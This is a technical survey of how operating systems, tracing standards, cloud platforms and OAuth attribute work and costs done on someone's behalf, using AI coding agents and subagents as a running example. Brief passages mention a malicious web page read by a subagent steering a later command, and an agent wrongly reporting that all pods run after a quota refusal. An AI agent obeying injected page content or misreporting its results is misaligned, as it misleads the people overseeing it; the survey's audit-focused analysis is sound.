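When a process asks a background service to do work, that work runs outside the requester's cgroup. If Alice's test starts a container through the Docker daemon, the container inherits neither the test's cgroup nor her login ID. An 8 GiB limit on Alice's task will not cover the container unless the daemon places the container under that limit. If the test sends a long query to a shared database, the processor time counts against the database's cgroup.

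The kernel here enforces the limit on Alice's task and correctly records which process did the work, but not who asked for it. Reumann, Mehra and colleagues worked on this problem for companies that host many customers on the same servers. Their "Virtual Services" gave each hosted service a resource budget and reduced interference between services that shared a database or name server.

Cinder solved this by changing how programs call services. It runs on HiStar, a research system in which the caller's own thread enters the service's memory and runs the service's code there. The thread keeps drawing on the caller's reserve, so the work counts against the caller without programs having to pass along the caller's name.

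Linux programs usually send a message to the service instead, and one of the service's own threads does the work. When Roy and colleagues made a Linux version of Cinder, they found that a service reading requests from a named pipe, a file-like channel between programs, generally cannot tell which process wrote them. The caller could include its process number and the reserve to charge, but a malicious caller could lie. Roy and colleagues concluded that a robust solution would need new communication mechanisms in the kernel.

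Even when each program is correctly identified, it can be unclear how to divide the energy they use together. On the phone that Roy and colleagues used, the radio stayed on for 20 seconds after any activity, so sending a single byte used about 9.5 joules on average. Nearly all of this energy would be attributed to whichever program woke the radio, and little to another program that used it while it was still on.

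Cinder's network service let waiting programs contribute energy to a shared reserve and turned on the radio when the reserve held enough. Roy and colleagues tested this with a mail checker and a news reader that each ran once a minute. Each had enough energy to turn on the radio only every two minutes, but together they had enough to do so every minute. Over 20 minutes, the phone used 1,083 joules, compared with 1,238 when the two programs turned on the radio independently.

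### Android's WorkSource

Android, Google's phone operating system, keeps Linux's message-passing approach and lets a service name the client it is working for, using an object called WorkSource. Android Developers' *WorkSource* describes this object as the source of work "that may be done by someone else". Android gives each app its own user ID, so the object can identify an app by that number.

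The underlying code, in a copy published by AICP, a project that makes its own version of Android, also defines a WorkChain. This is an ordered list with the initiator first, the performer last and any intermediaries between them. If app 5678 asks app 2456 to do something, the list is

$$[5678,\ 2456].$$

Android attributes the work to the first entry. The order is the same as in *SARC*'s delegation chain, but Android uses it to explain battery use. In this code, system services build full chains only if a setting is turned on. It is off by default, so they normally use a flat list of user IDs, which does not preserve the route.

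Android can also keep this label on a thread while the thread works. Gaillard's *Update documentation for ThreadLocalWorkSource* gives the example of a Bluetooth process that queries the power manager on behalf of an app called foo. Android automatically labels the work with foo's user ID, and code on the thread that handles the call can read it. This resembles a thread's binding to a resource container, but a label alone does not stop foo when it has used too much. The label's purpose is more modest. In another file in AICP's copy, a report that a Wi-Fi scan has started carries a WorkSource for "battery blaming".

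A service that can name its client could also attribute work to an app that didn't request it, so Android has a permission called `ATTRIBUTE_WORK_TO_OTHER_APPS`. Bayton's catalogue of Android system apps lists it among the permissions declared by AICore, Android's service for running AI models on the phone. Jetstream, a technology blog, found the permission in an AICore update released in March 2026. The blog interprets this to mean that the system can now attribute the work to the Recorder app when Recorder asks AICore for a summary. That fits the permission's name, but the declaration shows only that AICore requests the ability to name other apps, not how often or how accurately it does so.

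Android has a separate object, AttributionSource, for access to private data. Android Developers' *AttributionSource* gives the example of app A asking app B for contacts, which B must get from app C. The attribution chain runs from A through B to C, and the contacts return in the opposite direction. Keeping the whole chain also helps Android avoid blaming apps twice for one access.

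## Provenance graphs and request tracing, 2003 to 2021

Android's attribution chains work only if each app names the one it is working for. Without that information, an investigator has to rebuild the chain from computer records. Researchers studying break-ins did this with provenance graphs, which show how the processes and files on a machine affected one another. Engineers running large web services needed to follow one request through many machines, so they attached an identifier to it, a method called distributed tracing.

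### Walking back from a changed file

In 2003 Samuel King and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan presented BackTracker, a tool that helps an administrator who has found one sign of a break-in learn how the intruder got in. While the machine runs, BackTracker logs events in which one object affects another, such as a process starting another process, writing a file or receiving data from the network. After the break-in, a second program reads the log backwards and collects everything that could have affected the suspicious object.

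A shortened version of King and Chen's own example shows the method. The administrator knows that file X was wrong by time 10, and the log contains these events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | process A creates process B |
| 1 | B writes file 1 |
| 2 | B writes file 2 |
| 4 | A creates process C |
| 5 | C reads file 1 |
| 6 | C writes file X |
| 7 | C reads file 2 |

The program starts with only X in the graph. It skips the event at time 7 because C is not yet in the graph. At time 6 it adds C, which wrote X, and then looks only for things that affected C before time 6. It adds file 1, then A, which created C, and then B, which wrote file 1. It leaves out file 2 because C read it only after writing X.

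The graph follows data as well as process ancestry, and the two can lead to different people. In March 2003 an intruder broke into a deliberately vulnerable test machine through its web server and left a malicious program on it. One of the two researchers later logged in, noticed the program and ran it out of curiosity. It replaced several system programs, including the one that handles logins. The parent links from the malicious process lead to the researcher's session, and an inherited login ID would also have identified the researcher. BackTracker also followed the program file back to the process that had downloaded it, and from there to the web server.

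The log for that day held 155,344 objects and 1,204,166 events. Tracing back from the altered login program reduced this to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, still too many to read. Much of the remainder came from files that nearly every session touches. A shell reads its history file when it starts and writes to it when it exits, so each session seems to depend on all the earlier ones. After King and Chen filtered out four such files, along with unchanged files and small helper processes, the graph had 24 objects and 28 events. They warned that ignoring a file can also remove a real link in the attack.

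Logging added almost no overhead on the test machine, which was idle most of the time. When King and Chen loaded it with a web-server benchmark and continual compiling, logging slowed it by 9% and produced 1.2 GB of compressed data per day.

Some links pass outside the machine. If an intruder steals a password, leaves, and logs in with it a week later, BackTracker can trace the damage to that login but cannot connect the login to the theft. The same gap exists when an intruder steals a cloud key and uses it later.

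### Dependence explosion

BackTracker treats a process as a single object, so it assumes that anything the process has read may have affected anything it writes later. This is reasonable for a command that runs for a second, but it works badly for a browser or server that runs for days, because each new output seems to depend on every earlier input, a problem researchers call dependence explosion.

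Suppose a server handles $n$ requests in turn, with one input and one output each. The graph links the first output to one input, the second to two, and so on, for a total of

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

With 200 requests that makes 20,100 possible links, of which only 200 are real if the requests are independent.

Lee, Zhang and Xu, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, staged an attack using a mail program and the Firefox browser. Over 29 minutes, a user visited 11 websites and viewed 14 emails. One email linked to a malicious page, and clicking the link led to the download of a program that opened a back door. The graph from the standard Linux audit log contained 251 network connections. Most were made by Firefox, and the file could have come through any of those. The investigator also couldn't tell from the graph which email had contained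 the link.

Choosing the connection closest in time to the file's creation would have wrongly identified Google as the source, because Firefox loads several pages at once and queues file writes. Treating each thread as a separate object would have lost the real link, because one thread loaded the page and another wrote the file.

BEEP, a system by Lee and colleagues, splits a process into units, each of which is one pass through the program's main loop, with its own inputs and outputs. Long-running programs typically wait for an event, handle it and go back to waiting, and the researchers found this structure in all 94 such programs they examined. Some jobs take more than one unit, as when one thread queues a file write for another, so BEEP also logs the memory accesses that link those units. It finds the loops and memory accesses by observing the program during training runs, then modifies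 the program to log them, without needing its source code.

| Graph | Processes | Files | Network connections | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email case, audit log | 51 | 15 | 251 | 354 |
| Email case, BEEP | 10 | 2 | 6 | 23 |
| Average for 100 files, audit log | 95.3 | 188.3 | 201.1 | 786.0 |
| Average for 100 files, BEEP | 7.2 | 18.1 | 10.9 | 67.3 |

The 100 files are the better evidence because Lee and colleagues chose them at random from a day's use of a volunteer's laptop. On average, the graphs shrank by a factor of 13.5. BEEP slowed the programs they timed by less than 1.4%. It increased log data by between 0.6%, for a simple download tool, and 37.1%, for Firefox.

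The main risk is that BEEP will fail to connect units when a program passes work between them in a way that never came up in training. The investigator could then lose the trail to the real source. *MPI*, a later system, avoids training by having developers annotate the program's own tasks. In its evaluation, it produced cleaner graphs than BEEP and had lower overheads.

An agent scaffold runs model calls and tool calls in the kind of loop that BEEP looks for. Splitting the scaffold's process at each pass through the loop could show which pass started which command, but it would remove fewer dependencies than it does in a web server, because the model usually receives much of the earlier conversation at each step. If a subagent reads a malicious web page at step 3, that page may still influence a command at step 40, so the dependency between them may be real.

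### CamFlow and whole-system capture

Other researchers tried to record every flow of information on a machine from inside the kernel. The early systems were hard to maintain. PASS, an influential one, required changes to 87 existing kernel files, and its second version took more than two years to develop.

*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2017) presents CamFlow, which changes nine kernel files. CamFlow relies on hooks that Linux already provides for security modules. The kernel calls these hooks whenever a process tries to use a file, a network connection or another kernel object, and CamFlow records the flow of information if the other modules have allowed it.

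CamFlow adds a new version of an object to the graph each time information flows into that object. If a process reads a file and later writes to it, the graph links the old version of the file to the process and the process to the new version. This prevents loops and preserves the order of events, much as BackTracker's time limits do.

Recording everything added 2% to the time to compile the Linux kernel and 11% to a mail-server benchmark. In the cloud benchmarks, the largest drop in speed was 22%, for one database operation. A single fetch of Google's home page produced about 12 kB of provenance data, and leaving out directories and permission checks reduced that by only 20%.

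An investigator who knows in advance what to follow can save much more. CamFlow can record a single program, user or cgroup and, optionally, everything that object goes on to affect. If Alice's scaffold ran her commands in their own cgroup, CamFlow could record those commands and ignore the rest of her laptop. Pasquier and colleagues note that such a record is incomplete by design, so whoever sets the filter has to know which questions will come up later.

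The same machinery can also stop an action. CamFlow can label sensitive data and copy the label to everything the data reaches. When a process tries to send something off the machine, a program can check for the label instead of searching a graph that keeps growing. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* extends this with CamQuery, which analyses provenance while the system is running.

CamFlow can follow data between machines by matching the network packets that one sends with those that another receives. Both machines must run CamFlow, and someone must have access to both records. Alice is unlikely to get kernel records from her cloud provider.

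### Identifiers that travel with a request

Distributed tracing requires less of each machine. X-Trace, a research system from 2007, added a task identifier to a request, and each program and network layer copied it into whatever it sent on. Dapper, which Google described in 2010, arranges each trace as a tree of spans, the timed steps in a request, and labels each span with its own ID and its parent's. Google's engineers added the tracing to software libraries that most of the company's programs already shared, so the developers of those programs had little to do.

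Other tracing tools followed, each with its own way of labelling a request. Google (2019) cites Zipkin's B3 format and its own X-Google-Cloud-Trace as examples. A trace could break when a request reached a service that used a different tool, so the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) defined a common format, Trace Context. According to W3C's *Trace Context publication history*, the format became a full standard in February 2020, and an updated version followed in November 2021.

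W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a line called `traceparent` that travels with a web request:

`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | `00` | which version of the format this is |
| `trace-id` | `0af7…319c` | identifies the whole trace |
| `parent-id` | `b7ad…3331` | the caller's ID for this request |
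| `trace-flags` | `01` | the caller may have recorded its part |

### One request across three services

Suppose Alice's test program places an order with an online shop. The order service calls a payment service, which calls a receipt service. With the identifiers from W3C's own example, the headers would be:

| Sender | Receiver | `trace-id` | `parent-id` |
|---|---|---|---|
| test program | order service | `0af7…319c` | `b7ad…3331` |
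| order service | payment service | `0af7…319c` | `00f0…02b7` |
| payment service | receipt service | `0af7…319c` | `b9c7…18e1` |

Each service keeps the trace ID and replaces the parent ID with one of its own. It also sends a record of its span to a collector, which uses the parent IDs to assemble the tree.

The header holds only one parent ID. The receipt service receives the payment service's ID for the call, but nothing about the order service or the test program. Android's WorkChain carries the full path along with the work, whereas here the path is available only once the collector has the records from every program on it.

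If the payment service drops the header, the receipt service finds no `traceparent` in the request and, under W3C's rules, creates a new trace ID. The collector ends up with two traces, one running from the test program to the payment service and another starting at the receipt service with no record of its caller. An investigator could try to match them by time, but this becomes unreliable if the shop handles many orders at once.

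The outcome is better if the payment service records nothing but still forwards the header unchanged. The receipt service receives `00f0…02b7` as its parent ID, so the order service appears to have called it directly. The trace omits the payment service but leads back to the test program.

The standard requires a tracing tool that receives the header to pass it on, but lets a service restart the trace for privacy reasons, such as when a request comes from outside the company. It cannot force services to comply. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) still lists broken traces as a problem for developers, caused by services losing the header or restarting the trace.

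A request may go unrecorded even when every service passes the header along. Recording every request takes substantial resources, so many systems keep only a sample, and W3C gives one trace in a hundred as an example. That rate is enough to find out which service is slow, but someone trying to learn who deleted a particular file would have a 99% chance of finding no trace of the request. The flag in the header's last field indicates that the caller may have recorded its part, but the next service does not have to record its own.

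The identifiers are also easy to fake, because nothing in the header shows who created it. W3C warns that a malicious caller could reuse trace IDs until the monitoring data became useless, or request so much recording that the service's owner received a large bill.

### Baggage

The trace header cannot contain Alice's name. W3C forbids personal information both there and in `tracestate`, a companion header in which tracing tools store data of their own. To carry facts about a request, W3C designed a separate header called `baggage`. One of the examples in W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024) happens to fit:

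`baggage: userId=alice`

If every service passed this on, the last one could write Alice's name in its log even though it had never dealt with her. It could also count her usage against a quota, which the trace ID alone does not allow.

However, W3C only recommends that services forward baggage. A platform that does so must forward all of it if it has no more than 64 entries and 8,192 bytes. Above either limit, the platform may drop entries in any order, so Alice's name could be lost while a trivial entry is kept. Services may also change the entries. The standard gives no key a fixed meaning, so `userId` could be the person who made the request, the account that paid for it or the owner of the data, depending on who wrote the program.

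W3C also advises application owners to keep confidential information out of requests that leave their own systems. A careful company would therefore remove Alice's name when her test calls an outside cloud service. If the name got through, it would prove little, because any caller can write `userId=alice`.

### Alice's task in PROV

In 2013 W3C published PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance that CamFlow's graphs extend. PROV has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a message. An activity is something that happens over time, such as a running process. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software responsible for an activity.

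Most PROV relations describe what happened. An activity `used` an entity, an entity `wasGeneratedBy` an activity, and one activity `wasInformedBy` another if it used an entity that the other generated. `wasAssociatedWith` connects an activity to a responsible agent. `actedOnBehalfOf` connects a delegate to the agent it acted for, optionally for a particular activity.

The request to fix a failing test could look like this in PROV, with some optional details left out:

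| Hand-off | PROV statements |
|---|---|
| 1. Alice to the main agent | `actedOnBehalfOf(mainAgent, alice, fixTest)` |
| 2. Main agent to subagent | `actedOnBehalfOf(subagent, mainAgent, investigate)` |
| 3. Subagent to shell command | `wasInformedBy(command, investigate)`<br>`wasAssociatedWith(command, subagent)` |
| 4. Command to test program | `wasInformedBy(testRun, command)` |
| 5. Test program to cloud service | `wasInformedBy(cloudCall, testRun)`<br>`used(cloudCall, storedKey)`<br>`wasAssociatedWith(cloudCall, teamAccount)` |

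An investigator who starts at `cloudCall` can follow the `wasInformedBy` statements back to the command. The command leads to the subagent, and the two `actedOnBehalfOf` statements lead from the subagent to Alice, the originator.

Different software would have to supply different rows. The scaffold has to supply the first two. CamFlow could observe the events in hand-offs 3 and 4, but it would associate the processes with Alice's user account instead of the subagent. A trace could cover hand-off 5 if both the test program and the cloud service supported tracing.

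The table contains no statement that anyone acted on behalf of the team whose account supplied the key. Perhaps the team had agreed that coding agents could use the account for tests, or perhaps somebody had simply left the key in a shared file. The processes, files and network messages would be identical in both cases. If the team had agreed, someone could add

`actedOnBehalfOf(subagent, teamAccount, cloudCall)`

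but that person would have to know about the agreement from somewhere else.

A PROV record contains whatever its author asserts, so adding the statement would not prove that the agreement existed. PROV's definition of delegation also covers an agent that assigns the role to itself. In one of the specification's examples, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them bear some responsibility, but PROV does not specify how much. It also has no standard field for the limits of a delegation, such as permission to read the team's test data but not delete it.

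Provenance graphs and traces can therefore show that Alice's request caused the cloud call, but whether she or her agent was authorized to make it depends on a separate statement from someone entitled to grant that authority. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove more generally that identical logs and traces can fit different assignments of actions to delegations. They conclude that systems must record the delegation when the action occurs.

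## Attribution and quotas on cloud platforms, 2010s to 2026

Cloud platforms can record part of a delegation when an action occurs, because a program must get its authority from the platform before acting. How much they record varies by provider and often depends on settings the customer must turn on.

### Roles and service accounts

Customers usually give a program on a rented server its own identity instead of an employee's key. AWS calls this identity a role, Google Cloud a service account and Microsoft a service principal. A program using an employee's key would have all of that person's permissions, including those it didn't need, and would stop working when the person left the company.

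If ten engineers and three scheduled jobs all share a role called `StorageWriter`, the log shows that name for everything they do with it.

The role may also have permissions that its users lack. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that anyone who assumes a role receives a session with the role's permissions, and lists access to otherwise unavailable resources as one reason to use roles. The role's permissions replace the caller's during the session. This breaks attenuation on purpose, as Unix's set-user-ID programs do.

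### Assuming a role on AWS

A program assumes a role by sending an `AssumeRole` request to AWS's Security Token Service, using its existing credentials. The request specifies the role and a label for the session, called the role session name. If the role's trust policy allows the caller, AWS returns temporary credentials for the program's later requests. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records the `AssumeRole` request and most of those later requests.

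The caller chooses the session name, although administrators have been able to require a particular one since April 2020, according to AWS's *Now easily identify the identity responsible for the actions performed using IAM* (2020). Even a session named `alice` may not be enough to trace an action to Alice, because a program can use one role's credentials to assume another, which AWS calls role chaining. The second session has its own credentials and name, and its log entries don't include the first role.

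Griggs describes in *Keep track of AWS user activity with SourceIdentity attribute* how investigators used to follow the access keys from one role to the next. That could mean piecing together log entries from several accounts. AWS (2021) introduced an attribute called source identity to avoid this work.

A caller sets the source identity when it assumes an AWS role. AWS attaches the value to every request in that session and to any further role session in the chain. Nobody can change it, and AWS refuses a request to assume the next role with a different value. This resembles the immutable login ID on Linux, but it also works between machines and between accounts because AWS controls both ends of each hand-off.

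Configuration mistakes are also easier to notice with source identity than with a trace header, which can be lost without causing an error. When one role assumes another, the first role's permissions and the second role's trust policy must both allow the source identity to be passed. If either does not, the `AssumeRole` request fails.

AWS does not control the value of the source identity. An administrator can require it to match the caller's user name or have the company's login system supply it. Without such a rule, Alice's software could set it to `bob`. CloudTrail also doesn't capture the source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of someone who signed in through their employer's identity system.

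AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes where each piece of information appears:

| Information | CloudTrail field |
|---|---|
| Role in use | `sessionIssuer`, inside `sessionContext` |
| Session name | last part of `arn`, also in `principalId` |
| Source identity, when a caller assumes a role | `sourceIdentity`, inside `requestParameters` |
| Source identity, in later actions | `sourceIdentity`, inside `sessionContext` |
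| AWS service that made the request | `invokedBy` |
| Resource for which a service made the request | `inScopeOf` |
| User of AWS's workforce login service | `onBehalfOf` |

The name `sessionIssuer` is easy to misread. In a role session it identifies the role, not the person who assumed it.

### Alice's request through two roles

Suppose Alice asks the agent on her laptop to delete an old storage bucket, a top-level container for files. The agent uses her AWS key to assume `TestRunner`, a role in her team's account. It then uses `TestRunner` to assume `StorageWriter`, a role in the storage team's account, and deletes the bucket. CloudTrail would record three main events, with K1 and K2 standing for the temporary keys:

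| Event | Identity in the record | Key used | Key issued | Source identity, if set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume `TestRunner` | user `alice` | Alice's | K1 | `alice` |
| Assume `StorageWriter` | `TestRunner/run-17` | K1 | K2 | `alice` |
| Delete bucket | `StorageWriter/cleanup` | K2 | none | `alice` |

Without a source identity, the storage team sees only that `StorageWriter/cleanup` deleted the bucket. They can search their own log for the event that issued K2, because AWS logs a cross-account role assumption in both accounts. That event leads them to the other account. But the event that issued K1 is only in the log of Alice's team, so someone there has to find who obtained K1.

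With a source identity, the deletion entry includes `alice`, so the storage team needs only its own log. Like the first entry in Android's WorkChain, the source identity preserves the originator but not the route, so the deletion entry still doesn't mention `TestRunner`. The source identity also doesn't distinguish Alice from her agent, since the agent started with her key.

If the agent ran on a cloud server instead, it would normally start with the server's role. Alice's request would reach it as a message, so AWS would have no record of her. The agent's software could set the source identity to `alice` when it assumed the next role, but the log would be only as reliable as that software.

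### Google Cloud's delegation records

When someone acts through a service account, Google Cloud automatically adds the caller to the record. If Alice creates short-lived credentials for a service account and uses them, the log entry normally gives the service account as the main identity and lists Alice under `serviceAccountDelegationInfo`. According to Google Cloud's *AuditLog*, a longer chain is listed in the order the delegations happened. The names come from identities Google has authenticated, so Alice's software cannot choose them.

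A program can also obtain a service account's authority in ways that leave less in the record. Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts* covers these cases:

| How the program gets its authority | Main identity in the log | Where a person appears |
|---|---|---|
| Someone creates short-lived credentials | service account | same entry, in `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` |
| It uses a stored service-account key | service account | a separate entry shows who created the key |
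| It runs on a machine with the account attached | service account | a separate entry shows who created the machine |
| A Google service runs a job for someone | the service's own account | same entry, in `serviceDelegationHistory`, for some services |

When software uses a stored key, the log records which key was used but not who used it, and the person who created the key may have left years ago. If an account is attached to the machine instead, an investigator can find out who created the machine, but other people may have sent requests to the software on it since then.

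The last row covers work that AWS's source identity can miss. Google's field gives the original user, the service's account and sometimes the job, but only some Google services fill it in.

Google now also offers Agent Identity, which gives each agent its own identity instead of a shared service account. Google Cloud states that nobody can impersonate these identities and that a replacement agent gets a new one, even if it has the same name and code. This makes it easier to tell which agent acted. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* says the logs show both the agent and the user when the agent acts on the user's behalf, but only the agent when it acts on its own authority. An agent that Alice started may therefore leave no record of her if it uses its own permissions.

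Google's log format also has a `callerAgent` field for information about a calling agent. In the current reference, that field has no contents defined.

### Microsoft's agent identities

Microsoft manages agents through Entra, its identity service, and defines an agent identity as a special service principal with no credentials of its own. A template called a blueprint obtains access tokens for the identity, and many agents can share one blueprint.

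The token identifies the agent separately from the subject, the identity whose access is in use. Much like the standard `act` claim, this lets a service distinguish the two. Microsoft describes three arrangements:

| How the agent acts | Subject (`oid`) | Agent (`azp` or `appid`) |
|---|---|---|
| For Alice | Alice | agent identity |
| On its own authority | agent identity | agent identity |
| Through its own user account | agent's user account | agent identity |

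Another claim identifies the agent's "parent", which here means the blueprint it was made from, not the agent that started it. Microsoft recommends logging the parent but not using it to grant access, since that would let in every agent made from the same blueprint.

In Microsoft's audit logs, an agent's user account produces ordinary user events, so a reader who checks only the event type may mistake the agent for a person. Microsoft's guide to these logs describes an `agentType` property that marks agents, but programs reading the log through Microsoft's interface must send a special header to receive the value for an agent's user account. In a June 2026 FAQ, however, Microsoft states that audit logs don't distinguish agents by default and advises looking up each object's ID. An investigator should check whether the property is present before concluding that no agent was involved.

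### Pods created by Kubernetes controllers

In AWS and Google's systems, one party sends another a request, so a name can be attached to it. Kubernetes often works without such a request. Users describe what they want to exist, and programs called controllers keep checking that description and changing the cluster until it matches.

Suppose Alice creates a Deployment, an object that describes a program and how many copies should run. Each copy runs in a pod, a group of one or more containers. Ehira, Kotani and Okabe (2024), in *Distributed Tracing for Cascading Changes of Objects in the Kubernetes Control Plane*, set out the steps:

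| Step | Identity in the audit log |
|---|---|
| Alice creates the Deployment | Alice |
| The Deployment controller creates a ReplicaSet, which sets the number of pods | Deployment controller |
| The ReplicaSet controller creates the pods | ReplicaSet controller |
| The scheduler assigns each pod to a machine | scheduler |
| The kubelet on that machine starts the containers and reports their status | kubelet |

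According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, the built-in controllers have separate service accounts only if an administrator starts their manager program with a specific option. Otherwise they all use the same credential and appear in the log under the same identity.

This can make a change hard to explain. In a 2022 forum thread, *If HPA is not enabled, why does deployment automatically set replica to 0?*, a log entry for a deletion lists the ReplicaSet controller as the user. The entry is correct, but the controller was only acting on a description that someone or something else had changed.

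The controllers don't call one another, so a trace header could not carry Alice's name between them. Ehira and colleagues explain that a controller sees an object's current state, not who changed it or when. Changes can also merge. If Alice asks for three pods and an automatic scaling program raises the number to five before the controller acts, the controller sees only a request for five.

Ehira and colleagues propose putting an identifier on each object, which controllers copy to whatever they change next. When changes merge, the controller creates a new identifier and sends a list of the old ones to a separate server. The system was designed to measure delays, but the same links could help with attribution if the first link were tied to a user. Developers would have to add support to each controller.

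In Kubernetes, a pod normally has a reference to its ReplicaSet, which has one to its Deployment, so an investigator can often trace a pod back to its Deployment and find the audit log entry showing who created it. The references don't show who edited the Deployment later. If Alice created a Deployment with three pods and Bob raised the number to five, all five would have the same owner.

The volume of logging makes it harder to find an action's originator. For *Sharpening Kubernetes Audit Logs with Context Awareness* (2025), Franzil, Armani and colleagues ran 238 kinds of action on a three-machine cluster. Each new Deployment produced one entry for the user's action and about 16 more for its consequences. Three namespace deletions produced 408 entries with no direct link to the original action.

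Franzil and colleagues built K8NTEXT, which uses rules and a machine-learning model to group an action with its consequences. They report that it does this accurately for simple and complex actions. Because K8NTEXT infers these links, an investigator should give them less weight than links that the system recorded at the time.

### Handing an identity to a workload

A pod that calls the Kubernetes API needs an identity of its own, called a service account, and whoever creates the pod can choose which one it uses. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, last updated in January 2026, permission to create workloads "implicitly grants the API access levels of any service account in that namespace". That permission also gives access to passwords and other secrets that a pod in the namespace can load.

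Kubernetes normally stops Alice from creating a role with a permission she lacks, but this attenuation rule doesn't cover the programs she starts. If she has the standard `edit` role, she can start a pod under a more powerful service account, and the pod can use the permission she lacks. Kubernetes recommends separating work that needs different levels of trust into different namespaces and treating boundaries within a namespace as weak.

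On AWS and Google Cloud, permission to start a machine doesn't include permission to choose the identity it runs under. To start a server with a particular role on AWS, a user also needs `iam:PassRole` for that role. Without this check, the service that starts servers could become a confused deputy, giving the user access to a role they had no right to use. Google requires `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` to attach a service account to a machine.

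Google logs the `actAs` check in an entry that includes the user and the service account. AWS does not log `PassRole` as a separate event, so an investigator has to look for the role in the entry for the server's creation.

Neither check requires Alice to have the role's permissions herself. An administrator might let her start a backup program that can read every database, even though she can't read any of them. The checks ensure that someone approved the pairing, but they don't limit the program to what Alice may do.

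### Quotas by account, project and namespace

Cloud quotas mostly apply to groupings of resources, such as an AWS account, a Google Cloud project or a Kubernetes namespace. A quota can therefore cover indirect work even when the logs don't name its originator.

Suppose a namespace has a quota of ten pods and Bob is using six. Alice creates a Deployment with eight replicas. Kubernetes accepts the Deployment, but the ReplicaSet controller can create only four pods before Kubernetes rejects the rest. The quota limits Alice's Deployment even though the controller makes the requests for pods. But it doesn't give her a fair share, because it counts all the pods in the namespace regardless of who requested them.

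Alice's command still succeeds, because the refusal goes to the controller. An agent that checks only whether the command succeeded could wrongly report that all eight copies are running.

The standard `admin` role for a namespace doesn't include write access to quotas, so an administrator can't use it to raise the namespace's quota. This resembles the protection on an outer cgroup's limit. The quota applies only within the namespace. If one of Alice's pods uses a cloud credential to start a server elsewhere, that server counts against the cloud account's limits instead.

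Agents on Google Cloud have separate identities but can share a quota. Google recommends giving each agent permission to use its project's quota, and suggests it may be easier to grant this to all the project's agents at once. One busy agent could then leave too little quota for the others, even though each can be identified in the log.

Microsoft limits how many agent identities a customer can create. According to the June 2026 FAQ, management platforms from other companies can create at most 250 identities per blueprint when they act on their own permissions. Microsoft's own agent platforms are exempt, as are other companies' platforms when they act for a user. Blueprints may use up to 95% of the customer's overall quota for directory objects. These limits prevent agents from filling the directory, but they don't cap how much work each agent does.

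### Cloud bills and model usage

AWS charges the account that owns a resource. If Alice's agent used `StorageWriter` to start a server in the storage team's account, that team would pay for it. A source identity in CloudTrail would help the team find out why, but it would not move the charge to Alice's team.

Companies divide their bills further with cost tags, which are labels such as `project=checkout` on servers, databases and other resources. The provider adds up the charges for each tag. A tag describes a resource and usually doesn't follow a request, so it can't show how much of a shared database's cost came from one user's queries. Resources created indirectly can also lack the tag. If an automatic scaling service starts five servers without copying the tag, their cost appears in the account's total but not the project's.

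Kubernetes complicates attribution because the basic cloud bill lists machines, and each machine may run pods from many teams. AWS and Google offer options that divide a machine's cost among its pods or namespaces, but these don't identify who caused a controller to create each pod.

Companies that sell access to AI models usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and use an API key to identify the customer. If Alice's agent starts five subagents that all use her key, the key's total includes all their calls but doesn't show which subagent made each one. If her whole team shares the key, the total also doesn't show how much of the usage was Alice's.

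Providers group API keys into larger units. In 2025, Anthropic's usage reports could break down tokens by key or workspace, while its cost reports broke down spending by workspace but not by key. OpenAI used projects in a similar way and set rate limits for organisations and projects, not for individual users. Anthropic's customers could set workspace limits that added up to more than the organisation's limit, which still applied across all workspaces. Linux cgroups allow the same over-commitment.

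| Total | Indirect work it includes | Can it be split by user? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS account bill | anything in that account | only with tags or other records |
| Cost tag | resources that carry the tag | only if users don't share resources |
| Google project quota | anything that draws on the project | not from the total |
| Kubernetes namespace quota | pods that controllers create there | no |
| Model API key | every call made with the key | only if each user has a key |
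| Model workspace or project | calls made with any of its keys | only if each user has a key |

Most of these totals cover indirect work as long as it stays inside the same account, namespace or key, but an agent's work may extend beyond them. For example, Alice's failing test led to charges on two accounts, and neither bill has an identifier for the task that caused the charges.

Billing data also arrives too late to enforce a spending limit. AWS updates the figures in its budgeting tool only a few times a day, so an agent that keeps starting servers overnight could be over budget for hours before Alice receives a warning.

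## Access tokens that name both the user and the agent, 2020 to 2026

AWS, Google and Microsoft each record delegation in their own fields, which don't follow Alice's request into another company's service. OAuth, the standard that lets someone give an application access to something such as a calendar without handing over a password, works across companies. It is nearly two decades old, as Flanagan (2026) notes in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*.

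Under OAuth, Alice signs in to an authorization server and approves an application's request for access. The server issues an access token, which the application sends to the service it wants to use. The token has a scope, a list of permitted actions such as `tests.read`. Many of these tokens are JWTs (JSON Web Tokens), short signed texts containing fields called claims. Because the server signs the token, the service can detect a forged or altered name, which it couldn't do with `userId=alice` in a baggage header.

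A token can identify Alice without identifying the agent that is using it. In January 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. It defines how a program can trade one token for another and how the new token can list the parties involved, including both Alice and the agent.

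### Trading one token for another

Suppose the service that stores Alice's test data accepts OAuth tokens, and each agent has a token that identifies it. The exchange could go like this:

1. Alice approves access, and the authorization server issues a token with her as the subject.
2. The main agent sends that token back to the server along with its own. The server returns a token with Alice as the subject and the main agent as the actor.
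3. The subagent sends the token from step 2 along with its own, and receives a token that lists both agents.
4. The subagent presents its new token to the test-data service.

The subagent's request in step 3 has these parts:

| Parameter | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | a fixed value that asks for a token exchange | yes |
| `subject_token` | the token from step 2 | yes |
| `subject_token_type` | the kind of token that is | yes |
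| `actor_token` | the subagent's own token | no |
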